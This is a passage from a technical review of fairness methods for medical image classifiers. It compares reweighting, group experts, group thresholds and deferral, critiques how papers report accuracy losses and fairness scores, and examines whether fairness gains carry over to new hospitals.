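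Such penalties can still narrow the gap on new images. A classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group, so almost anything that worsens a network's predictions also makes its error rates more equal. The argument applies less well to medical models. For example, Zhang and colleagues stopped training once the worst group's AUC on held-out patients stopped improving, which may be long before a network memorises its training images.

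If the problem is poor performance on new images, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic photographs by blending similar faces that shared a label, and added them for whichever group was doing worst. With 160,000 original images and four groups defined by sex and label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy also rose, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 to 25 points. Choosing a model by that gap alone would have meant rejecting the more accurate one.

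Results on medical images are more mixed. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on images of skin lesions, 51,450 chest X-rays from Boston, and eye scans of 3,300 patients, some with glaucoma. Two of the methods remove group information, one with an adversary and the other with contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of patients with the same diagnosis. Each cell below gives the lowest group AUC, then the highest, which is calculated from the reported gap.

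| Images and attribute | Standard training | Adversary | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 0.828 / 0.855 | 0.829 / 0.846 | 0.818 / 0.825 |
| Skin lesions, age | 0.751 / 0.882 | 0.729 / 0.881 | 0.707 / 0.865 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.815 / 0.831 | 0.794 / 0.808 | 0.817 / 0.837 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 0.817 / 0.821 | 0.813 / 0.815 | 0.822 / 0.826 |
| Glaucoma, sex | 0.805 / 0.829 | 0.818 / 0.832 | 0.795 / 0.806 |
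| Glaucoma, race | 0.781 / 0.847 | 0.783 / 0.849 | 0.745 / 0.821 |

The contrastive method's result for skin lesions and sex is a clear case of levelling down. The gap shrank from 0.028 to 0.008, but the AUC fell by 0.010 in one group and 0.030 in the other. For age, both methods lowered the worst group's AUC and widened the gap. However, the contrastive method slightly raised both figures on the X-rays, as did the adversary on the glaucoma scans. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the glaucoma test set had 900 patients, so differences below about 0.01 are hard to interpret.

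### Which alternatives need to know the patient's group?

Several methods are designed to help the worse-served group without removing group information. All use the sensitive attribute during development, and some also need it for each new patient.

| Method | Needs the attribute at diagnosis? |
|---|---|
| Removing group information from the representation | No |
| Reweighting or balancing the training data | No |
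| Adding synthetic images of the worst-served group | No |
| Distillation from group-specific teachers | No |
| Learning when to pass a case to a doctor | Not necessarily |
| Multicalibration for demographic groups | Yes |
| Group-specific experts | Yes |
| Putting demographic information back | Yes |
| Group-specific thresholds | Yes |

Hospitals nearly always know a patient's age and sex, but they are less likely to know race and ethnicity. In the COVID-19 study, ethnicity was missing from the records of 18% of the Oxford test patients and 22% of those in Portsmouth. A method that needs ethnicity at diagnosis would require a fallback for about one patient in five.

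### Reweighting and distillation

Data balancing is the simplest alternative, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it did as well as any more complicated method. A stronger version, GroupDRO, increases the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In Tan and colleagues' six comparisons, it did little harm but also little good, changing the overall AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 and the worst group's AUC by between −0.007 and +0.007.

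One reason may be the problem Zietlow and colleagues describe. If a network already classifies a group's training images correctly, it learns little from giving those images more weight. Collecting data from more patients in that group adds information, which reweighting cannot do.

Distillation is meant to provide the benefits of specialised models without requiring the patient's group. In a method called FairDi, developers first tune a separate "teacher" network for each group. They then train one "student" network on all patients, using both the teachers' outputs and the recorded diagnoses. The hospital runs only the student, which needs only the image. The student can still read group information from the image and use it. The method is likely to be weakest for small groups, because there are few patients on whom to tune their teachers.

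### An expert for each group

Tan and colleagues' own method, FairSDE, encourages the network to encode the patient's group, the opposite of what fair representation learning does. During training, a second classifier predicts the group from the representation, and the encoder learns to make this prediction easier. The method also learns a centre for each combination of group and diagnosis, and pulls each patient's representation towards its own centre and away from the others. Each group gets its own final layer. With two groups and two diagnoses, the extra layers add only about 2,000 parameters.

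A specialised model can be worse than a shared one when a group is small. The method therefore keeps the standard model as a fallback and compares the two for each group on validation patients. It offers two selection rules:

1. The greedy rule gives each group whichever model does better for that group.
2. The gap-minimising rule tries every combination of models, discards any that leaves a group worse off than under standard training, and prefers a small gap between the groups.

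Using the standard model for everyone always satisfies the no-harm condition, so a solution always exists. In all six medical comparisons, the method's average AUC was higher than that of standard training, by 0.002 to 0.007 overall and by 0.004 to 0.009 in the worst group. The method avoids the accuracy loss but leaves most of the unfairness. For skin lesions and age, for example, the gap only narrowed from 0.131 to 0.122.

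The individual runs on the glaucoma scans show two weaknesses of the greedy rule. First, its guarantee covers only the validation patients, of whom there were just 300, so the rule can still harm a group on the test patients. In one run, it gave a group the expert, and that group's test AUC was 0.837 instead of 0.838, a negligible loss. Second, in another run, the rule rejected an expert that would have done better on the test patients.

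The other weakness lies in the gap-minimising rule. In the third run, the expert was better for both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model for both | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.016 |
| Expert for both (greedy rule) | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.010 |
| Expert for group 1 only (gap-minimising rule) | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.002 |

The gap-minimising rule kept group 2 on the standard model, although a better one was available, because improving that group's results would have widened the gap. No group fell below the standard model, so the result counts as fairness without harm. But group 2's patients got a worse model than they could have had, with no benefit to group 1, so the rule levelled down relative to the best available model.

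A simpler design, with separate final layers on top of an ordinary representation, sometimes did better still. On the glaucoma scans, with sex as the attribute, it reached an AUC of 0.844, against 0.816 for standard training and at best 0.823 for FairSDE. That dataset has nearly equal numbers of men and women. On the skin lesions, where group sizes are uneven, the same design lowered the worst age group's AUC from 0.751 to 0.737. Whether separate layers help seems to depend on group size.

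### Putting demographic information back

*FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) removes demographic information from the image features and then returns it in a controlled form, to keep what is medically useful about a patient's age or sex. One network learns to predict age, sex and race from chest X-rays. The diagnostic network learns features that are as unrelated as possible to those of the first network, and an adversary checks for any remaining demographic information. A small additional network then uses the patient's recorded age, sex and race to calculate how much to scale and shift the diagnostic features.

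Giving the model the recorded attribute is meant to let it use a real difference in disease rates directly, without relying on the image, which may carry misleading associations with a group. The finished model therefore has access to group membership, and it could learn an unfair difference in the training labels as easily as a real one.

Gao and colleagues report that the method reduced unfairness for four chest X-ray findings while maintaining accuracy. They tested it on data in which they had deliberately enlarged the differences between groups. For cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, they selected training images so that disease rates differed between groups by about 16 percentage points. A patient's group then predicts the diagnosis better than it normally would, which favours a method that uses the group. The benefit could be smaller where groups have more similar disease rates.

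### Group-specific thresholds

FairREAD also sets a separate threshold for each group, which any developer can do with an existing model without retraining it. Suppose sick patients in group A have scores spread evenly between 40 and 100, and healthy ones between 10 and 70. In group B, every score is 10 points lower. With a threshold of 55 for both groups, the model detects 75% of sick patients in group A but only 58% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 45 raises its sensitivity to 75%. Each group's AUC is unchanged because the ranking of patients within the group is the same, and group A's results stay the same. However, group B's false positive rate rises from 8% to 25%, the same as group A's.

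This works fully only when the groups differ by such a shift. It could suit the pattern Lotfinia and colleagues found for race on chest X-rays, where AUCs were similar but error rates at a shared threshold differed. If the model ranks patients less accurately in one group, no threshold can give that group the same sensitivity and specificity as the other without making the other group's performance worse.

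FairREAD sets each group's threshold where sensitivity and specificity are closest. It does not directly compare the groups, so one could end up with 80% on both measures and another with 70%. It also treats a missed disease as no worse than a false alarm, and it uses the training images, on which a network's scores usually separate sick from healthy patients better than they do on new images. A developer would do better to set thresholds on held-out patients, but estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 50 sick patients in a group, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

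Separate thresholds also raise a medical objection. If the scores are calibrated, doctors would act on, for example, a 10% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another. Zhang and colleagues note that training for equalized odds usually has the same effect less visibly, because it distorts the scores while the official threshold stays the same. Decisions may then no longer match the risk levels in clinical guidelines. Separate thresholds at least make the difference visible, so a hospital can debate it.

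### Passing difficult cases to a doctor

A model can also leave some decisions to people. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system that learns how reliable its models are for different groups and divides cases between those models and human experts. It doesn't need the patient's group to make a diagnosis. On the researchers' own benchmark, it gave a better balance of accuracy, fairness and human effort than methods that handled fairness and the division of work separately.

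Sending difficult cases to doctors takes up their time instead of reducing accuracy, and the gain depends on the doctors. If they miss a disease more often in one group, sending them that group's difficult cases could bring back the gap that the system was meant to close.

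## How do researchers report and justify a loss?

Most readers first learn of a loss of accuracy from a phrase in an abstract, such as "only a slight decrease". That description depends on which measure of accuracy the researchers used, which model they compared with, which patients they averaged over and how many times they trained the model. Five papers on X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs and heart recordings show how much these choices matter.

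### A slight decrease in an average

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported results for their network, which separates disease features from demographic features inside one encoder. They used the Stanford X-ray collection for four tasks (enlarged heart, pleural effusion, collapsed lung and no finding) and tested on 34,809 images. Combining sex, two age bands and White or non-White ethnicity gave eight groups. These are averages over the four tasks, in percent:

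| Model | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.80 | 76.44 | 15.41 | 5.95 |
| Sun and colleagues | 83.36 | 75.47 | 10.86 | 5.01 |
| Resampling | 83.09 | 75.98 | 14.30 | 5.78 |
| Adversary | 81.83 | 74.11 | 15.73 | 5.56 |
| FairREAD | 82.08 | 74.07 | 19.44 | 6.46 |

The new method narrowed the equalized-odds gap by 30% and lost 0.44 points of AUC, less than any of the five other fairness methods compared. "Slight" is a fair word for that loss. But balanced accuracy fell by 0.97 points, so the sum of sensitivity and specificity fell by 1.94 points. That would mean about 2 more missed cases per 100 sick patients if the whole loss came from sensitivity, or about 2 more false alarms per 100 healthy patients if it came from specificity. Sun and colleagues don't report which happened.

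An average over four tasks can also hide an uneven loss. If AUC fell by 1.76 points for collapsed lung and not at all for the other three tasks, the average would fall by 0.44 points.

The paper gives gaps between groups but no group's own results. The AUC gap narrowed by about 1 point, which could happen in very different ways, as these invented figures show:

| | Worst group's AUC | Best group's AUC | Gap |
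|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.00 | 85.95 | 5.95 |
| Fairer model, first possibility | 80.60 | 85.61 | 5.01 |
| Fairer model, second possibility | 79.50 | 84.51 | 5.01 |

The first possibility helps the worst-served group and the second is levelling down. The published averages could result from either. Sun and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeat training runs for these figures, so a second run might have produced a loss of 0.1 points or 1 point.

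The size of the loss also depends on the comparison model. A version of the network trained to predict disease and demographics side by side, without any fairness terms, had an AUC of 82.21. Adding the fairness terms raised this to 83.36, which is 1.15 points above that version but 0.44 below standard training. For a hospital, standard training is the right comparison because it is the obvious alternative.

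The reported gain needs the same scrutiny. The abstract reports a 59% reduction in a new measure, which compares the pattern of similarities between patients in the disease representation with the pattern in a representation trained on demographics. But a probe identified patients' sex with 82.5% accuracy, down from 86.2%.

### Two claims of no loss

Hou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their projection method achieves fairness "without compromising accuracy". They studied 375 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running research project. Of these, 224 were cognitively normal, 121 had mild cognitive impairment and 30 had Alzheimer's disease. The sensitive attribute was sex. Their method is a fair version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for features that two kinds of data share, in this case MRI scans and PET scans of tau,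 a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Each figure is an average over five random splits into training and test sets, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Classifier's input | MRI: AUC | MRI: equalized-odds gap | Tau PET: AUC | Tau PET: equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 0.811 | 8.4 | 0.811 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary CCA | 0.782 | 2.0 | 0.791 | 1.5 |
| Fair CCA | 0.773 | 1.4 | 0.798 | 1.0 |

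On MRI, AUC fell from 0.811 to 0.773, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Hou and colleagues concede in their discussion that the method "necessarily trades some accuracy for fairness".

The abstract's claim fits precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) better, since these barely moved on MRI, from 0.612 to 0.611. But precision and recall are equal in nearly every entry for the brain scans. This happens when researchers pool all the diagnoses before calculating, which makes both numbers equal to plain accuracy. If Hou and colleagues did this, the model was right about 61% of the time. A program that called everyone cognitively normal would be right about 60% of the time, so the model's score could drop only about one percentage point before it did no better than that program.

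The first row of the table has a more serious problem. Its results for MRI and tau PET are identical on all six measures in the paper, including the standard deviations, although the two scans record different things. The same twelve numbers also appear under ordinary CCA for a synthetic dataset that contains no patients. At most one of the three sets is likely to be genuine. It probably belongs to one of the brain scans, because its precision and recall are equal, unlike in the other synthetic entries, but there is no way to tell from the paper which scan. The baseline is therefore unreliable for at least one of them, and the true loss could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

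Two competing methods have duplicated results. One has identical results for both scans, and the other has the same results on MRI as on the synthetic data, including an AUC of 0.537. The claim that fair CCA beats these methods on MRI has little support until the authors correct the table.

The comparison with ordinary CCA is more usable because those brain-scan results don't repeat. The fairness constraint changed AUC by −0.009 on MRI and +0.007 on tau PET, and it narrowed the equalized-odds gap by 0.6 and 0.5 points. The standard deviations across the five splits were 0.017 to 0.027 for AUC and 0.5 to 1.8 points for the gap, so neither the loss nor the gain is clearly distinguishable from chance.

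Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, also concluded that they had reduced bias "without loss of performance". They used ADNI data on 757 people, 157 with Alzheimer's disease and 600 with mild cognitive impairment, and tried five methods of reducing differences between the sexes. The results of one method, adversarial training, vary with the random numbers that start the training, so they trained the model 100 times and kept the run with the best combination of performance and fairness. That run had a balanced accuracy of 88.9%, against 85.2% to 88.3% for the four standard models.

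Picking the best of many runs can produce an apparent gain by chance. If balanced accuracy is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 runs will on average be 2.5 points above the mean. The published figure will overstate the accuracy a hospital could expect unless the researchers choose the run on one set of patients and measure its accuracy on another.

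The fairness result depends on the measure. In the chosen run, the shares of men and women with a positive prediction differed by only 0.1 points. The same run scored −0.165 on the equal-odds difference, where zero is ideal, while plain logistic regression with no bias mitigation scored −0.036. Neufang and colleagues consider this measure particularly relevant in clinical use. However, the test set contained only about 20 women with Alzheimer's disease, so one patient could change the sensitivity for women by 5 points, and the difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

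The abstract also presents a fall in disparate impact from 1.167 to 0.823 as a reduction in disparity. Disparate impact is the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive results, so the ideal is 1. The ratio went from about 17% above the ideal to about 18% below it.

The study's best evidence that fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy comes from a simpler method, which adjusted the input data to reduce their correlation with sex before training a logistic regression. Balanced accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.1%, and the equal-odds difference shrank from −0.036 to −0.003. But the accuracy gain reflects corrected classifications for only eight patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the original equal-odds difference ran from −0.19 to 0.13.

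### A score that combines the gain and the loss

Some researchers condense the trade-off into a single number. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, proposed one called Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency (FATE), and Sun and colleagues use it to rank methods. FairAdaBN itself does not remove group information. It rescales the features inside the network separately for each group, so it needs to know the patient's group at diagnosis. The score is

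FATE = (A_m − A_b) / A_b − λ × (G_m − G_b) / G_b

where A is accuracy, G is a fairness gap, b marks the baseline model and m the fairer one. The weight λ sets how much fairness counts, and Xu and colleagues set it to 1.

Their main test used 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, with light and dark skin as the groups. Standard training had an accuracy of 87.53% and a gap of about 1.00 point in how often the model correctly ruled out a condition. FairAdaBN had an accuracy of 84.72% and a gap of 0.48 points. The calculation is:

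- change in accuracy: (84.72 − 87.53) / 87.53 = −0.032
- change in the gap: (0.48 − 1.00) / 1.00 = −0.52
- FATE = −0.032 + 0.52 = 0.488

The paper reports a FATE score of 48.79 (scores are multiplied by 100), more than double the next-best method's 20.63. The model lost 2.81 points of accuracy, or about 93 extra errors in a test set of about 3,300 images, and narrowed the fairness gap by about half a point. The accuracy loss counts as 3 in the score and the narrower gap as 52, because FATE divides each change by its starting value and the gap started near zero.

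The same model also narrowed the gap in sensitivity from 10.40 to 7.67 points. This improvement was five times as large, but its score was only 23.04 because the initial gap was larger.

With λ = 1, the formula simplifies to

FATE = A_m / A_b − G_m / G_b

A program that gives every patient the same answer has no gap between groups, so the second term of the FATE score is zero and the score is always positive. Sun and colleagues use balanced accuracy in the formula, and such a program has a balanced accuracy of 50%. It would score 65 in their comparison (50 / 76.44 = 0.654), while their own method has the highest score reported in the paper, at 28. The ranking depends heavily on the weight λ, which both papers left at 1. With λ = 0.35, this program would score about 0 and their method about 9. Xu and colleagues advise readers to set λ to suit the application and not to use FATE without the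 underlying accuracy and fairness figures.

Small gaps also make the score unstable. Xu and colleagues trained FairAdaBN with three weights on its fairness penalty:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Gap (points) | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 1.26 | −29.10 |
| 1.0 | 84.72% | 0.48 | 48.79 |
| 2.0 | 84.57% | 1.10 | −13.38 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the score went from clearly harmful to the best in the paper and back. Each row averages three runs, and in the last row the standard deviation of the gap was 0.60 points, larger than the improvement that produced the score of 48.79. With a different network, accuracy fell by almost 7 points, from 87.32% to 80.40%, but the method still scored 21.82 because it narrowed the sensitivity gap.

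Sun and colleagues tested FairAdaBN on chest X-rays and got a FATE score for equalized odds of 1.33, compared with 23.45 in the original paper, which used skin photographs. The two studies also used different accuracy measures, so the lower score is not a failed replication.

### A clinical threshold from a paper on credit scores

A loss is easier to defend if it brings a model's fairness gap under an accepted limit. In *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, Naeem (2026) compared ten models that detect heart abnormalities from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Naeem's own model uses the patient's age and sex as inputs instead of removing them. Naeem considers an equalized-odds gap between men and women clinically acceptable if it is below 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The table below includes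 F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one score with a maximum of 1.

| Model | F1, men | F1, women | Equalized-odds gap | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.8992 | 0.7605 | 0.2134 | No |
| Standard network, reweighted | 0.8712 | 0.8105 | 0.1234 | No |
| Standard network with an adversary | 0.8456 | 0.8121 | 0.0923 | Yes |
| Naeem's network | 0.9031 | 0.8873 | 0.0423 | Yes |

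Because the paper reports results for each sex, readers can see which group did worse. The adversary raised F1 by 0.052 for women and lowered it by 0.054 for men. Reweighting's F1 was 0.0016 lower than the adversary's for women and 0.0256 higher for men. A hospital that used the threshold to filter models would reject reweighting and keep the adversary.

Naeem also uses an explicit rule, 0.7 × F1 − 0.3 × gap, to combine the two aims and decide when to stop training the new model. Applied to the overall F1 scores, the rule puts reweighting very slightly ahead, at 0.543 against 0.542. Naeem states that these weights are a value judgement and might reasonably differ elsewhere, but gives no such caveat for the 0.10 threshold.

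Naeem credits the threshold to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds. That paper contains no such threshold and no medical data. Its case study is about credit scores and race in the United States. Hardt and colleagues warn that meeting their criterion does not prove a model is fair. They construct two situations in which the outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which itself determines whether people repay. Only the first looks like profiling, but no test based on those statistics can distinguish the two.

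The best-known numerical limit in the fairness literature, the "four-fifths rule", also comes from outside medicine. Under this rule, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) traces it to guidelines on selecting employees that a California commission issued in October 1972. The rule compares selection rates, while the ECG threshold concerns errors.

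Neither limit works well for judging missed disease. Suppose a model finds 90% of sick men and 81% of sick women. The gap is 0.09, which is below the ECG threshold, and the ratio is 0.90, so the model would also pass a four-fifths rule applied to sensitivity. Yet it misses 100 of every 1,000 sick men and 190 of every 1,000 sick women. A model can also pass both tests by levelling down, which means doing worse for the better-served group without helping the other.

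Naeem's figures also need some caution because the paper lists 9,514 normal recordings in a test set of 3,226. Its "95%" confidence intervals extend only one standard deviation either side of the mean, although the accompanying note gives the correct multiplier of 1.96. The corrected interval for the new model's gap would be about 0.033 to 0.052, still well below 0.10.

### How well the justifications hold up

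Only one of the five papers gives accuracy for each group, and the number of training runs varies widely.

| Paper | Authors' description of the accuracy result | Accuracy for each group | Training runs behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Slight decrease | No | No repeats reported |
| Hou and colleagues | No compromise | No | Five random splits |
| Xu and colleagues | Small drop | No | Three |
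| Neufang and colleagues | No loss | No | Best of 100 |
| Naeem | Better accuracy and fairness together | Yes | Five |

Without results for each group, "the loss is small" is hard to assess, because a small group can lose far more than the average.

Researchers can also dismiss a loss because it is smaller than the variation between runs. In Hou and colleagues' comparison with ordinary CCA, the fairness gain was also smaller than that variation, so anyone who discounts the loss for this reason has to discount the gain too. A small study may fail to detect a loss that matters, so a claim of no important loss requires setting the largest acceptable loss in advance and including enough patients to test for it. Retraining the model and evaluating it on the same test patients doesn't settle this, because it measures how much the result varies with training, not how much it would vary with other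 patients.

Naeem also notes that the remaining 1.75% difference in F1 between men and women approaches the 2–5% by which cardiologists differ from one another. But two cardiologists can disagree on 4% of recordings and still make as many mistakes for men as for women, whereas the model's gap consistently disadvantages women. Elsewhere, Naeem more reasonably calls the same gap clinically meaningful and says it needs further work.

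The last justification is that some accuracy must be given up for equity, a view Hou and colleagues take in their discussion. This justifies a loss only if patients gain something from it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training lowered AUC by 1.97 points and slightly widened the equalized-odds gap. Even when the gap narrows, the loss is necessary only if no other method could have achieved the same fairness with a smaller loss, and Dehdashtian and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested fell well short of the best possible trade-off.

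Hardt and colleagues justify the loss on different grounds. They calculated a lender's profit under each fairness criterion, assuming that lending to someone who defaults is about 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. Requiring only equal true positive rates would preserve 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. They consider such losses reasonable because the lender bears them and can reduce them by collecting better data on the groups it predicts badly.

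That argument applies only partly to medicine. If a fairer diagnostic model raises more false alarms, the hospital bears some of the burden because its doctors have to check them, but missing more disease harms patients, who cannot improve the model.

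## Do fairness gains hold across hospitals and types of data?

A gain in fairness can justify a loss of accuracy only if the gain holds for the patients on whom a hospital will use the model. Most papers measure it on patients from the same source as the training data. Papers that test more broadly often call their method robust or general, but these words can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

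| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method works on several datasets | Researchers retrain the method on each dataset, tune it as carefully as standard training, and compare the two across all the datasets |
| The method works on several kinds of data | The same comparison, with more than one dataset of each kind, such as X-rays, skin photographs and heart recordings |
| One trained model stays fair at a new hospital | Researchers freeze the model and its threshold, then measure each group's errors on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data |

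Suppose adversarial training halves the gap between patient groups in the rate of missed disease at each of five hospitals, with a new model trained at each one. A sixth hospital that plans to train its own model then has good reason to try the method. A hospital that wants to buy one of the five existing models still has very little evidence of how fair that model would be for its own patients, because nobody has tested any of the models outside the hospital where it was trained.

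### Ten datasets and no clear winner

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical images, is one of the most thorough tests of whether fairness methods work across datasets. It compared eleven algorithms on ten public datasets, training more than 7,000 models. The datasets ranged from 110 to 370,955 images and included chest X-rays, skin images, retina photographs, heart and lung CT, eye scans and brain MRI. One algorithm was standard training. Five others try to remove group information, using an adversary, a similar penalty or feature splitting. The rest were resampling, separate final layers for each group, and three methods that aim at general robustness.

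None of the methods in the study was significantly better than standard training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served group or the AUC gap between groups, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or a different one. Some methods that ranked above standard training on data from the same source ranked below it on data from a different source.

The tests on new sources were limited to two pairs of datasets: the Boston and Stanford X-ray collections, and two sets of brain scans from scanners of different magnetic strength. Only the X-ray pair involves a move between hospitals.

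How the researchers chose among trained models mattered more than the algorithm. Developers usually keep the version with the best overall performance. The researchers also tried keeping the one with the highest worst-group AUC, among versions where no group could do better without another doing worse. With standard training and no fairness method, this rule gave a significantly higher worst-group AUC and no significant loss in overall AUC.

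### What the rank test can detect

The MEDFAIR researchers wanted to know which algorithm is better in general, so they ranked the algorithms on each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test gives the smallest difference in average rank that counts as significant:

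critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of comparisons, and q grows with k. At the usual 5% level, q is 2.34 for three algorithms and 3.22 for eleven. An invented example with three algorithms and four datasets shows how demanding this is. The table gives the worst group's AUC, with ranks in brackets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Method M | Method N |
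|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 (2) | 0.82 (1) | 0.77 (3) |
| 2 | 0.70 (3) | 0.75 (1) | 0.71 (2) |
| 3 | 0.85 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.84 (3) |
| 4 | 0.66 (3) | 0.72 (1) | 0.67 (2) |
| Average rank | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Method M ranks first on every dataset and beats standard training by 0.03 to 0.06. Its lead of 1.5 ranks is below the critical difference of 2.34 × √(12/24) = 1.66, so the lead is not statistically significant.

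MEDFAIR's ten datasets provide 20 combinations of dataset and attribute. With eleven algorithms, a method would need to rank about 3.4 places above standard training on average for the difference to be statistically significant. The tests on new sources allow at most 10 combinations, which raises the threshold to about 4.8 places out of a possible 10. Age and sex in one dataset also involve the same patients, so the combinations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The comparison of selection rules involved only three options, so a difference of about 0.7 places was enough, and the observed difference was about 1.

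The Nemenyi test is strict partly because it compares all 55 pairs of algorithms. A hospital mainly wants to know whether a method beats standard training, which takes ten comparisons. Correcting for only those ten would reduce the difference in average rank needed for significance from 3.4 places to about 2.9.

The null result therefore makes it unlikely that any of these methods wins by a wide margin on most medical image datasets, but a method could still bring a small improvement everywhere, or a large one on datasets with one particular problem. MEDFAIR suggests the second possibility. Resampling addresses small groups and splitting addresses misleading associations, while a real dataset may have both problems and wrong labels as well. The rank tests could also miss a method that evens out error rates at the threshold in use, because all three measures are based on AUC.

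SWAD, which averages many versions of the network from different points in training, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC in both settings. It does not use the patient's group, and even its lead over standard training was not significant.

### One trained model at new hospitals

The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues tested the third claim at much larger scale. The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, one for each combination of four X-ray tasks, four sensitive attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts. The algorithms include a marginal and a class-conditional adversary. The researchers then tested the models unchanged on X-rays from Stanford, two collections from Bethesda in Maryland, and hospitals in Alicante and Hanoi.

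In Boston patients, large gains in fairness came with small losses in AUC, but the fairer models had larger calibration gaps for the "no finding" label. The correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age groups, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large the calibration gaps became.

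The same-source finding also held for skin and eye images, though the starting gaps differed greatly. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the sizes of these gaps. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps between age groups and between the sexes were below 2 percentage points, so there was little to correct. On 6,800 eye images, standard training left a 43-point gap in missed retinopathy (damage to the retina) between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and a 3-point gap between the sexes. The researchers did not test the skin and eye models on images from another source.

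For the X-ray models, accuracy carried over to the new hospitals in a predictable way. In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models with the higher AUC in Boston also tended to have the higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness did not behave like this:

- In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
- In three it was positive but weak, below 0.5.
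- In the remaining eight it was 0.5 or higher.

The correlation ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion and age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. In the first case, choosing the fairest Boston model would have worked very well. A hospital cannot tell from Boston data alone which case it is in.

### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into parts, using simple arithmetic:

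gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

Their example is a standard model trained at Stanford to predict the "no finding" label. There, it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of −0.1 points. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

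Fairness training on the original data can reduce only the first term. Even if it brings that term to zero, the other two stay the same, and Yang and colleagues found that those two made up a significant part of the gap across the tasks and attributes they examined. Reducing them requires knowing how the new patients or scanners differ, or collecting data from the group for which the model's performance drops most.

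### Which models travelled best

Developers usually have no data from the hospitals that will later use their model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model using only the original data. They discarded any model whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. They applied eight selection rules to the rest and compared the model each rule chose with the fairest model available at the new hospital, across 42 combinations of hospital, task and attribute.

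Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the six algorithms, the marginal adversary had the smallest gaps on average.

The published p-values, such as 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison of the two rules, make this look more certain than it is. No rank test on two sets of 42 results can give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. The test was probably run on the 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew to estimate uncertainty, in which case drawing more would have made the p-value smaller still. The evidence is also thin on some questions. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so just eight of the 42 combinations involve race, and all eight test the same move from Boston to Stanford. In the Hanoi collection, only about 44 of the 6,354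 images (0.7%) show a collapsed lung, so a gap between men and women in missed cases there depends on very few people.

### Removal that helps elsewhere and harms at home

This result seems to contradict Parikh and colleagues, who conclude that making representations independent of demographics is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. A close comparison of the two experiments resolves much of the conflict.

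Parikh and colleagues used a method that removes most group information and tested it on patients from the same source. Yang and colleagues mostly studied partial removal. Their 5% rule excluded any model that had lost much accuracy. They measured group information with a linear probe, which misses information that a stronger probe can detect, so a representation that scores best on that test may still contain a good deal about age or sex. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because an adversary that fails to remove the information still discourages the network from relying on it, which acts as regularisation. They advise reducing demographic information to the lowest level that still allows accurate diagnosis, which is close to what Yang's selection rule does.

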